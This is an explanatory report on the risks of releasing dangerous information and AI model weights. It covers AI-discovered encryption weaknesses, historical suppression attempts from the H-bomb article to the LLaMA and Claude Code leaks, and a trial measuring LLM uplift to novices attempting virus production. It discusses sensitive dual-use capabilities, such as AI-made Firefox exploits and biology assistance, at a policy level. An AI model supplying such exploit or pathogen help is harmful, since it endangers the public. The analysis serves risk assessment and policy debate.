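AI is also changing the risks of publishing security fixes for software. A published fix was less useful to attackers when few of them could turn it into an attack before users had updated. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits suggest that doing so is getting much easier.

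### The encryption warnings of December 2026

The public learned of two sets of AI discoveries about encryption in the same week of 2026. Anthropic published its results. The US government announced other discoveries, which AI companies had privately disclosed to it, but did not describe them.

Anthropic's results concern lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that designers hope will withstand quantum computers. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company released four theoretical papers, which it said it had produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new encryption standards. The algorithm beats older methods only at key sizes far beyond those in use. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026),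 three independent researchers called the attack completely impractical because the computer it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in a simpler kind of lattice.

Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing, but rumours still spread after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. According to iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, an Anthropic engineer then added to the speculation by saying on X that cryptographers had formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group. People who knew only that there was a secret imagined something much worse than the truth, and some came to believe that AI companies had broken the encryption that protects the internet. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft,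 said that Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me", The Block reported. A short statement of what the results did not affect would probably have prevented most of the scare without revealing anything sensitive.

The government's warnings came two days later, on 2 December. The NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the country's classified networks, issued a joint statement with two other government cybersecurity bodies. They said American companies had recently disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but they did not see "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

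In a separate notice, the NSA used stronger language and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, thinks the two documents are about different questions. Encryption may be safe from immediate, widespread attack, while spies record messages now in the hope of reading them in a few years.

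A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had made the disclosures. AI companies had found something relevant to encryption in use, and the NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods. The public does not know which systems are affected, how the weakness works or whether anyone could exploit it in practice. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

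Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, is one of the few people to have spoken publicly about a briefing. "Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. He added that he could not yet give all the details, and outsiders have no way to check his judgement.

Speculation began at once. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA had published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to protect websites. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the wording as a possible reason to abandon certain 256-bit elliptic curves sooner. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that this is his interpretation and that the agency has not confirmed it. Prince told people to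 assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected, although Valsorda pointed out that the guidance does not describe RSA as compromised. In Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, Kobeissi described the claim that 256-bit curves were broken as a hypothesis.

The agencies could hardly have avoided this. Defenders cannot replace a weak method unless they know which one it is, and telling them also lets everyone else learn where to search. In Bostrom's terms, the government withheld the data but created an attention hazard. That may well have been the best choice, because replacing encryption takes years and operators could not start without a warning.

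Shevlane and Dafoe's factors support both publishing and secrecy here. Organisations can defend themselves by switching to the new standards, and the large technology companies have promised to help. But adoption is slow. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies are set to take the necessary precautions in good time. Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, so keeping the details secret could remain useful even after everyone has switched.

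The new standards include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Anthropic had just reported lower long-term confidence in both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects others to improve that attack, but still advises against delaying adoption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that a single discovery cannot defeat them all.

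How long the undisclosed discovery will stay secret depends on who else can make it. The NSA and its partners referred to "companies" but did not make clear whether more than one had found the same weakness. If more than one had, a foreign laboratory whose model is a few months behind could probably find it too. The agencies expect "inevitable widespread use" of such AI, including by criminals and hostile states.

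## Attempts to suppress information after its release

Szilard and the H5N1 board tried to keep results out of print. Suppressing information is harder once it is public, because somebody has to find the copies and persuade or force their holders to delete them. Governments and companies have tried this with a magazine article, an encryption program, the key to a copy-protected disc, the plans for a plastic pistol and the weights of a language model. None of these attempts took the information out of circulation, though some achieved a useful delay and others mainly drew attention to the information.

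### The hydrogen-bomb article, 1979

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. Over six months he toured weapons plants with official permission, interviewed government employees and pieced together the design of a hydrogen bomb. A draft of his article reached an MIT professor, who sent it to the Department of Energy.

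On 9 March 1979, at the government's request, federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction to block publication while the case continued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren acknowledged that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large industry and skilled scientists to build the bomb. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

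Warren's main argument was that nobody can correct a mistake that leads to nuclear war, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law and a higher court can correct a judge's mistake. He called this a "disparity of risk" and ruled for the government, although he knew of no earlier ban of this kind in American history. The argument only works if a court can still keep the information secret, which was doubtful here. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, counts more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had already revealed part of the secret. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a detailed government report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said the report had been declassified by mistake, and Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put it in the public domain.

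In April a group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's sworn statements in the lawsuit had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was right, something nobody could have learned from open sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

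The department also provoked Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, and the winner would be the first person whose design was classified. In August he described his own design in a letter to another senator and sent copies to newspapers. The department classified this letter too and obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, which the order did not name, printed the letter in full.

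The government gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The injunction delayed the article by six months and cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees. It also made the article a national story and led to the publication of a second design. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of either design. This fits Warren's remark about industry and scientists, and suggests that getting a design was never the main obstacle.

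### PGP and the export rules, 1991–2000

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Zimmermann gave the program to friends to distribute within the United States. One of them, Kelly Goen, uploaded it to computer bulletin boards from several pay phones, and people in other countries had it within days.

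In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. Prosecution could have punished him and deterred others, but it could not have retrieved PGP. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. By then MIT Press had published the program's entire source code as a book, because officials let printed code leave the country while restricting the same code on a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them.

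Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, also challenged the rules in court, suing for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in 1999. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but in January 2000, before the rehearing, the government lifted most of the restrictions. Companies could now export most consumer encryption after a single review, and programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government.

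The rules had more effect on large companies, which had export licences to lose. Netscape and Microsoft gave foreign customers browsers with encryption deliberately weakened to a 40-bit key. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected this way in eight days, using about 120 workstations and some larger machines. Many programs kept the weak settings for compatibility long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use them.

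The American government slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, probably by several years, which must have helped agencies that read foreign messages. But the people with the strongest reasons to hide their messages could use PGP from the week of its release, while everyone else put up with weaker security.

### The disc key, 2007

A consortium of film and technology companies controlled AACS, the encryption system that protected films on HD DVD, an early rival of Blu-ray. On 11 February 2007 a user of the Doom9 internet forum published a 128-bit number that could be typed in 32 characters. With the right software, it unlocked every disc released by then.

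The consortium began sending takedown notices on 17 April under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American copyright law that also bans tools for breaking copy protection. On 1 May it wrote to Digg, a news site where users voted stories onto the front page. Digg began deleting posts and closing accounts, and users responded by posting the key faster than staff could remove it. Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, soon announced that the site would stop deleting it. By the next morning a Google search found nearly 300,000 pages containing the key, and by that Friday almost 700,000. People printed it on T-shirts, sang it and designed a flag whose colours encoded it. A copy remained in the Linux operating system until 2024, when a developer removed it in a routine clean-up.

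The consortium could also encrypt future discs so that the published key would not work on them, and cancel the keys of the software players that people had used to extract it. Owners of those players then had to install an update to watch new films. The consortium announced the first cancellations on 16 April, the day before it began sending notices. Enthusiasts later recorded how long each change kept new discs protected.

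| Version of the lock | First discs on sale | First known break | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | February 2007 | about ten months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | none |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | five days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | none |
| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | six and a half months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | six months |

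The table leaves out versions that the consortium never used and versions with missing dates. Even the longer periods may be overestimates, because someone who breaks a lock may not announce it. For example, one company sold a program that opened discs but did not publish the keys the program used.

Changing the key did not protect films already on sale, because the old key still unlocked them. It sometimes protected new films for half a year, which was probably long enough to matter commercially, and sometimes for no time. The takedown notices seem to have greatly increased the number of people who saw the key, without delaying its spread.

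### The printable pistol, from 2013

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, led Defense Distributed, a group that designed guns people could make at home. In May 2013 it published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that a 3D printer could produce. People, many of them outside the United States, downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days from a storage service based in New Zealand. The State Department then told Wilson to take the files down while it decided whether posting them amounted to exporting arms without a licence. Wilson complied, but copies had already reached The Pirate Bay, a site that indexes BitTorrent links, and remained available there.

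Wilson sued in 2015. The trial judge refused to let him repost the files during the case, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision two to one. Much as Warren had, the court reasoned that if Wilson published the files and later lost, they would remain on foreign sites essentially forever, whereas losing his right to publish during the case would harm him only temporarily. The argument was stronger for designs Wilson had not yet released than for the Liberator, which anyone could already download.

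In 2018 the State Department changed course and agreed to let Wilson publish. A group of states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement, one day before the planned relaunch. But Wilson had put files online a few days early, and Pennsylvania's attorney general said more than 1,000 people had downloaded plans for a rifle. After the ruling Wilson offered to sell the files and deliver them by post. The litigation went on until 2021, when the Ninth Circuit allowed the federal government to transfer control of such files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence for putting many of them online.

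For much of these eight years, the government and the states kept the files off the best-known site but could not remove them from the internet. Meanwhile, hobbyists elsewhere published better designs, so the original files mattered less and less.

### The LLaMA weights, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to all four models on the message board 4chan a week later. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon carried the model. One user proposed adding a download link to Meta's own GitHub page.

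Meta responded with copyright notices. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member posting as osanseviero announced that Meta had requested the removal of a page on the site. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl. Meta's agent had checked a sample of the project's forks, which are copies made by other users, and believed that all or most of them also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. But llama-dl was a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, so removing it did not remove the weights. The torrents had no central operator to whom Meta could send a notice.

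Nobody knows how many people had the weights by then, but developers were already building on the model. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software that let people run LLaMA on a laptop.

The notices made the weights harder to find. Meta's licence made companies wary of putting the model in their products, which encouraged others to build replacements. In April a group of companies and research institutes launched RedPajama, a project to recreate LLaMA's training data so that anyone could train a similar model without the legal risk. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use it commercially, after which few people had much reason to care about the leaked version.

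In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had forgotten a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it, and they put it back online, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. There were so few copies that a recall might have worked if the people who had them had been willing to cooperate.

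### Why the copies kept coming

Authorities often could not reach everyone who had the information. American officials could question Zimmermann and write to Wilson, but they could not do the same with everyone in Europe or New Zealand who had a copy. Even within the United States, the order against a newspaper in Berkeley did not stop one in Madison from publishing.

Copiers also changed the content to evade removal. This is easy with a short number like the AACS key, which fits in a song, but it is also possible with longer material. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a software update. The University of Hong Kong's *Claude's code* (2026) reports that the exposed archive contained nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, and that a rewritten version became the fastest-downloaded repository in GitHub's history. A rewrite is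 difficult to remove with a copyright notice because copyright covers how code is written, not what it does.

Trying to remove every copy can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories in response to Anthropic's notice. One belonged to a developer whose copy contained no leaked code. According to Analytics Insight, Anthropic said the notice had reached more repositories than it intended and cut it back to one repository and 96 forks.

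The first people to copy the information were often the hardest to persuade to stop. Hansen thought the government's secrecy was absurd, many PGP users saw encryption as a civil right, and Wilson wanted to show that gun control was futile. Demands to stop gave them another reason to continue. Deletion requests work best on people who have no strong feelings about the material, but those people are unlikely to make backups.

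### When suppression attracts attention

Attempts to hide information tend to make more people aware of it, which is known as the Streisand effect. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million over an aerial picture of her house, one of 12,000 images documenting the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the site hosting it in the following month. Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, named the effect after her in 2005.

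Showing that suppression backfired requires estimating how far the information would have spread without it. Streisand's photograph would hardly have spread at all. The disc key is another fairly clear case, because it had been public for more than two months before the notices and the deletions at Digg made it famous. But people had downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times before Wilson took them down, and LLaMA was on several torrents before Meta's notice to GitHub. The suppression attempts can't have caused that earlier spread, though they may have caused further spread.

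*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) studied the effect on a much larger scale. In late September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which millions of people in mainland China used. Many of them installed a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes traffic around such blocks. On 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. Because a VPN also opens sites that the government has blocked for years, the Instagram block increased the number of people in China using Twitter and Facebook, Hobbs and Roberts found. They also found that some people who had shown no interest in politics began to engage with the protests.

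They expect this mainly when censorship is sudden and blunt, and takes away something people are used to having. That description fits Digg, where users saw posts they had just voted for disappear. The quiet removal of a file that few people have seen fits it much less well.

The effect can also be modest. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that book bans in some American schools and libraries raised the banned books' circulation by 12% on average, compared with similar books that were not banned. People also sometimes look for blocked information because events have made it more valuable to them. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) describes an example. Some of the attention that follows a takedown may also be due to the importance of the material.

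### What friction achieves

Censorship can affect most people even when a determined person can get around it. Roberts's 2018 book *Censored* describes one way it does this, called friction, which makes information slower, costlier or more annoying to reach. A missing search result or a page that loads badly doesn't stop a determined reader, but many others will read something else. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, says such measures have big effects and considers China's firewall effective most of the time. The Instagram users could have installed a VPN earlier, but many did so only when they lost something they cared about.

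An experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) suggests that slight obstacles may be enough to suppress information. They gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead the students to read politically sensitive news, but temporary encouragement to visit foreign news sites did, and the habit persisted after the encouragement ended. Lack of interest had therefore kept the students from this news as much as the technical barrier had.

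Private companies can also slow the spread of information. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook said that it had removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. It also found more than 800 visually distinct versions, many of which users had altered to get past its filters. The video remained online, but far fewer people came across it than if Facebook had left the copies up.

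Evidence from China should be applied with care. The Chinese government controls the country's main internet connections and can punish people, whereas Meta had only copyright notices, so a company should expect to create less friction than that government does. The research also measures what millions of ordinary users do, and someone planning an attack may behave quite differently.

### The successes nobody hears about

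The disc key and PGP cases are famous partly because suppression failed, so they do not prove that suppression never works, though people often cite them that way. Successful takedowns usually go unreported, and the people involved may have good reason to keep quiet.

Suppose organisations make 1,000 attempts to suppress information, and 900 succeed. If the press reports half of the failures but only one success in 500, readers will hear of 50 failures and about two successes. About 96% of the attempts they know of will have failed, although 90% of all attempts succeeded. The numbers are invented, but they show why we can't use a list of well-known cases to work out how often suppression succeeds.

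Some removals leave a record. GitHub took down 20,517 projects after copyright complaints in 2023, according to TorrentFreak (2024), and very few of them made the news. In 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine agreed to revise it and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. The suppression worked because the copies had not been distributed and the publisher cooperated.

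Not every quiet removal is a success. Some of the projects GitHub deleted surely exist elsewhere, and in many other cases nobody wanted the material enough to keep it. Thousands of people will want a leading AI model on the day it is released, so the famous failures to suppress information are probably a better guide to what would happen than the average GitHub takedown.

### What carries over to weights

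Model weights are much larger than anything in the earlier cases. At 16 bits per weight, the four LLaMA models take up about 235 gigabytes, nearly 15 billion times the size of the disc key. That is too much to print on a T-shirt, and hosting it for thousands of people costs money. But a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download all four models in a little over five hours, and the 4-bit version of Kimi K3 in about 31 hours. Waiting that long would deter someone who is only mildly curious, but would be unlikely to deter a group that has a plan for the model.

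Copying weights also takes no understanding. Morland's readers would have needed an industry and a team of scientists to act on what he wrote, and much of the necessary skill was tacit knowledge. Someone who downloads a model needs only suitable hardware, some skill in using the model and free software to run it. LLaMA's users had such software within a week.

A takedown is therefore more effective against some harms than others. Removing a model from Hugging Face could prevent a good deal of the harm done by teenagers making fake nude pictures of their classmates, because many of them would not look for a torrent. It would probably do very little to stop a skilled criminal group or a state weapons programme. In either case, a quiet request to the main hosting sites seems less likely than a public threat to prompt more people to copy the model.

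The AACS consortium's other remedy, changing the encryption, is harder to apply to model weights. The consortium controlled the encryption on every new disc, but a developer has no comparable control over weights that other people hold. Defenders can sometimes change the targets of misuse instead, for example when a browser maker fixes a flaw that the model can exploit. They will have to keep making such fixes, and one of the consortium's encryption changes failed five days before the first disc to use it went on sale.

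## What fades or can still be withheld after release

A person with a copy of a dangerous file or recipe may still be unable to use it. Takedowns rarely recover the copies, so it matters what else people need to cause harm, and whether anyone can keep that from them. Economists use the word "complements" for things that are useful only together, such as a printer and ink.

Using a released language model mainly takes computing power, while building a weapon takes many things besides knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon besides the will to do so. The list includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computers, money and a place to test. It also includes institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and these can't be downloaded as model weights can.

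Some complements come from businesses that can refuse an order. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that people can buy synthetic DNA and pay outside laboratories to do parts of an experiment. A DNA company can check the customer and the sequence before it makes anything, and a cloud company can close an account. They can do this, and tighten their rules, long after the recipe or the weights became public. But a customer turned away by one supplier can try the next, so the barrier is only as strong as the least careful company able to do the job. Governments can also restrict some complements. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after a release if they target the right chokepoints.

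### The uninvention of nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Written knowledge that many people have stored will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge exists only in people and disappears if they retire or die without training successors. If all countries stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, later designers could still build them, but they would have to reinvent much of the work rather than simply copy old documents.

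The history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, supports this. In 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because engineering work the physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard.

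Even with a stolen design, Soviet designers still had much to do before they could build an atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Some of that time went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay overstates the importance of tacit knowledge. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

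The later case of Fogbank, a secret material used in some US warheads, fits the theory better. In the 2000s the US government found that it could no longer make the material. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who had made Fogbank in the 1980s had left. Engineers needed years and tens of millions of dollars to produce it again. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats this kind of knowledge loss as something a disarming country could bring about on purpose, along with dismantling the institutions and supply networks behind its weapons.

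The two sociologists qualify their claim in the version of the article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They concede that everybody now knows the bomb is possible, which would encourage anyone trying to rebuild it, and that some of the relevant skills survive in civilian nuclear power, mining and conventional weapons. They also note that every well-documented programme aimed to build a sophisticated arsenal, so a group content with one crude weapon might need far less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had warned that such a group could succeed if it obtained the nuclear material. He later co-authored an analysis that gave more weight to the skills it would need. Nobody is known to have tried, so the question remains open.

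For these reasons they still considered control of nuclear material essential. In a disarmed world, the need for tacit knowledge might delay a secret programme long enough for intelligence agencies to notice it.

A designer's practical judgement is lost when the last person who has it dies, but whatever practical judgement a language model has learned stays in its weights, which anyone can copy.

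### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Much of the argument about whether AI can replace tacit knowledge concerns biology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not from reading. Revill and Jefferson agree that tacit knowledge is important but think information technology has already eroded part of it.

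Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it to carry genes into cells. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

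The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to succeed. With only nine successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

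The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis afterward, it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it draws on far more of the data than just nine successes.

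*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyses the poor results and offers a different explanation. It compares the AI group's requests for materials in the DNA task with their laboratory notebooks. In the original count, 56 people had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 successes among 29 is a rate of 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

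The models often gave these participants incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. But correct advice would not have been enough for everyone, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been more able than the rest, in which case the others would do worse with the same plan.

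*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22% on that test, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61%. The novices may have used older models, but the gap suggests that they often failed to get the best answer from the model or to recognise it. This obstacle will probably shrink as people get used to the tools and developers make them easier to use.

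The laboratory trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But it is poor evidence about people who already have some training or about the models of late 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to find the equipment and make all the steps work together.

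### What it costs to run a large model

Running the largest open models takes expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people usable access to it, and estimates what hardware two large models need. The table adds estimates for Kimi K3, using the paper's early-2025 chip prices and its rule that running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it.

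| Model | Bits per weight | Chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 8 H100s | $200,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with its longest inputs | 16 | 12 H100s | $300,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8 | 8 H200s | $256,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 12 H200s | about $384,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 48 H200s | about $1.5 million |

These costs exclude servers and electricity. They would stop a teenager, but not a government or a successful ransomware gang. A patient user can keep most of a model in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

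Most users never buy the chips needed to run a model themselves. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 for a million tokens of V3's output, which is several hundred thousand words. The host of such a service has as much control over its users as the provider of a closed model. Renting chips gives users more privacy. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the 12 chips for Kimi K3 would cost $864 a day. The rental company may not see what the model is doing, but it can ask customers who they are and cut off their access. Users avoid all of these checks only if they run the model on their own hardware.

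Cheaper chips lower this barrier slowly. If their price for a given performance halves every two years, the $384,000 set would still cost $96,000 after four years. Smaller models lower it much faster. Epoch AI found that models that run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year or less, so an ability may soon stop requiring the largest model. Some uses already cost little. GLM-5.3, for example, produced Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

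Hardware also limits how much someone can do with a model at once. A person with one set of chips can't run thousands of copies to attack thousands of companies. This limit matters less when someone needs only a few good answers to cause harm, such as help with one step of a laboratory procedure.

### Wider access and stronger leaders

Training costs fall too, so people can eventually reproduce a capability that nobody has released. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that recognises objects in photographs. Training one to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months.

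In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars in computing, which the training method turns into performance *p*. This gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ stands for the hardware and *f*ₐ for the algorithms. When either improves, the same performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. They call this the access effect. Each developer can also get more performance for the money it already spends, which they call the performance effect.

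Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on training, a small rival spends $10 million, and the cost of training a model of a given capability halves every six months. After a little over three years, the rival can train a model as good as the leader's first one. But the leader is still ahead, because its $1 billion now buys training that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, which can use their stronger models for defence. They might find a program's flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If a leading company publishes its weights, a rival gets its current model at once, without waiting three years or spending $10 million.

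The leader keeps its advantage only while better performance still matters. Once a model can imitate a voice well enough to fool a bank clerk, a better imitation adds little. Pilz and colleagues also warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a superior model can't defend against them adequately.

### What an old model can still do

Open models lose their commercial value quickly. Few companies want to build a product on LLaMA now that better models are free, and fewer people maintain the software and guides that make an old model convenient. This reduces casual misuse of the old model, because most people who want to do harm will also prefer a newer one.

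An old model keeps its capabilities when newer ones are released. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download in 2022, can still turn a photograph of a classmate into a fake nude. Its images are cruder than those of newer systems, but they can humiliate the victim just as badly.

An ability becomes less useful when its target changes, but many targets change late or not at all. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers using EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the NSA. Microsoft had published a fix for most of these computers two months earlier, but their owners had not installed it. The others ran versions of Windows too old to get the fix in time.

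Biological targets change even more slowly. A company can send a browser update to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, and people then have to agree to take it. A model released in 2026 that can help someone make a dangerous virus may be just as dangerous in 2036, even though it will be obsolete for other uses.

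## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Some of the harm from a published model could last for years. A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before it knows how large that harm will be, though it may know more in a few months. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to reason about such decisions while studying whether to build on wild land.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build on a stretch of wilderness. If it refuses this year, it can still agree next year, but nobody can restore the land after the company has built on it. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method is biased towards building if the government expects to learn more about what the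 land is worth. The government can use that information only if it has not yet allowed building, and the usual sum leaves out the value of keeping that option, which economists call quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year.

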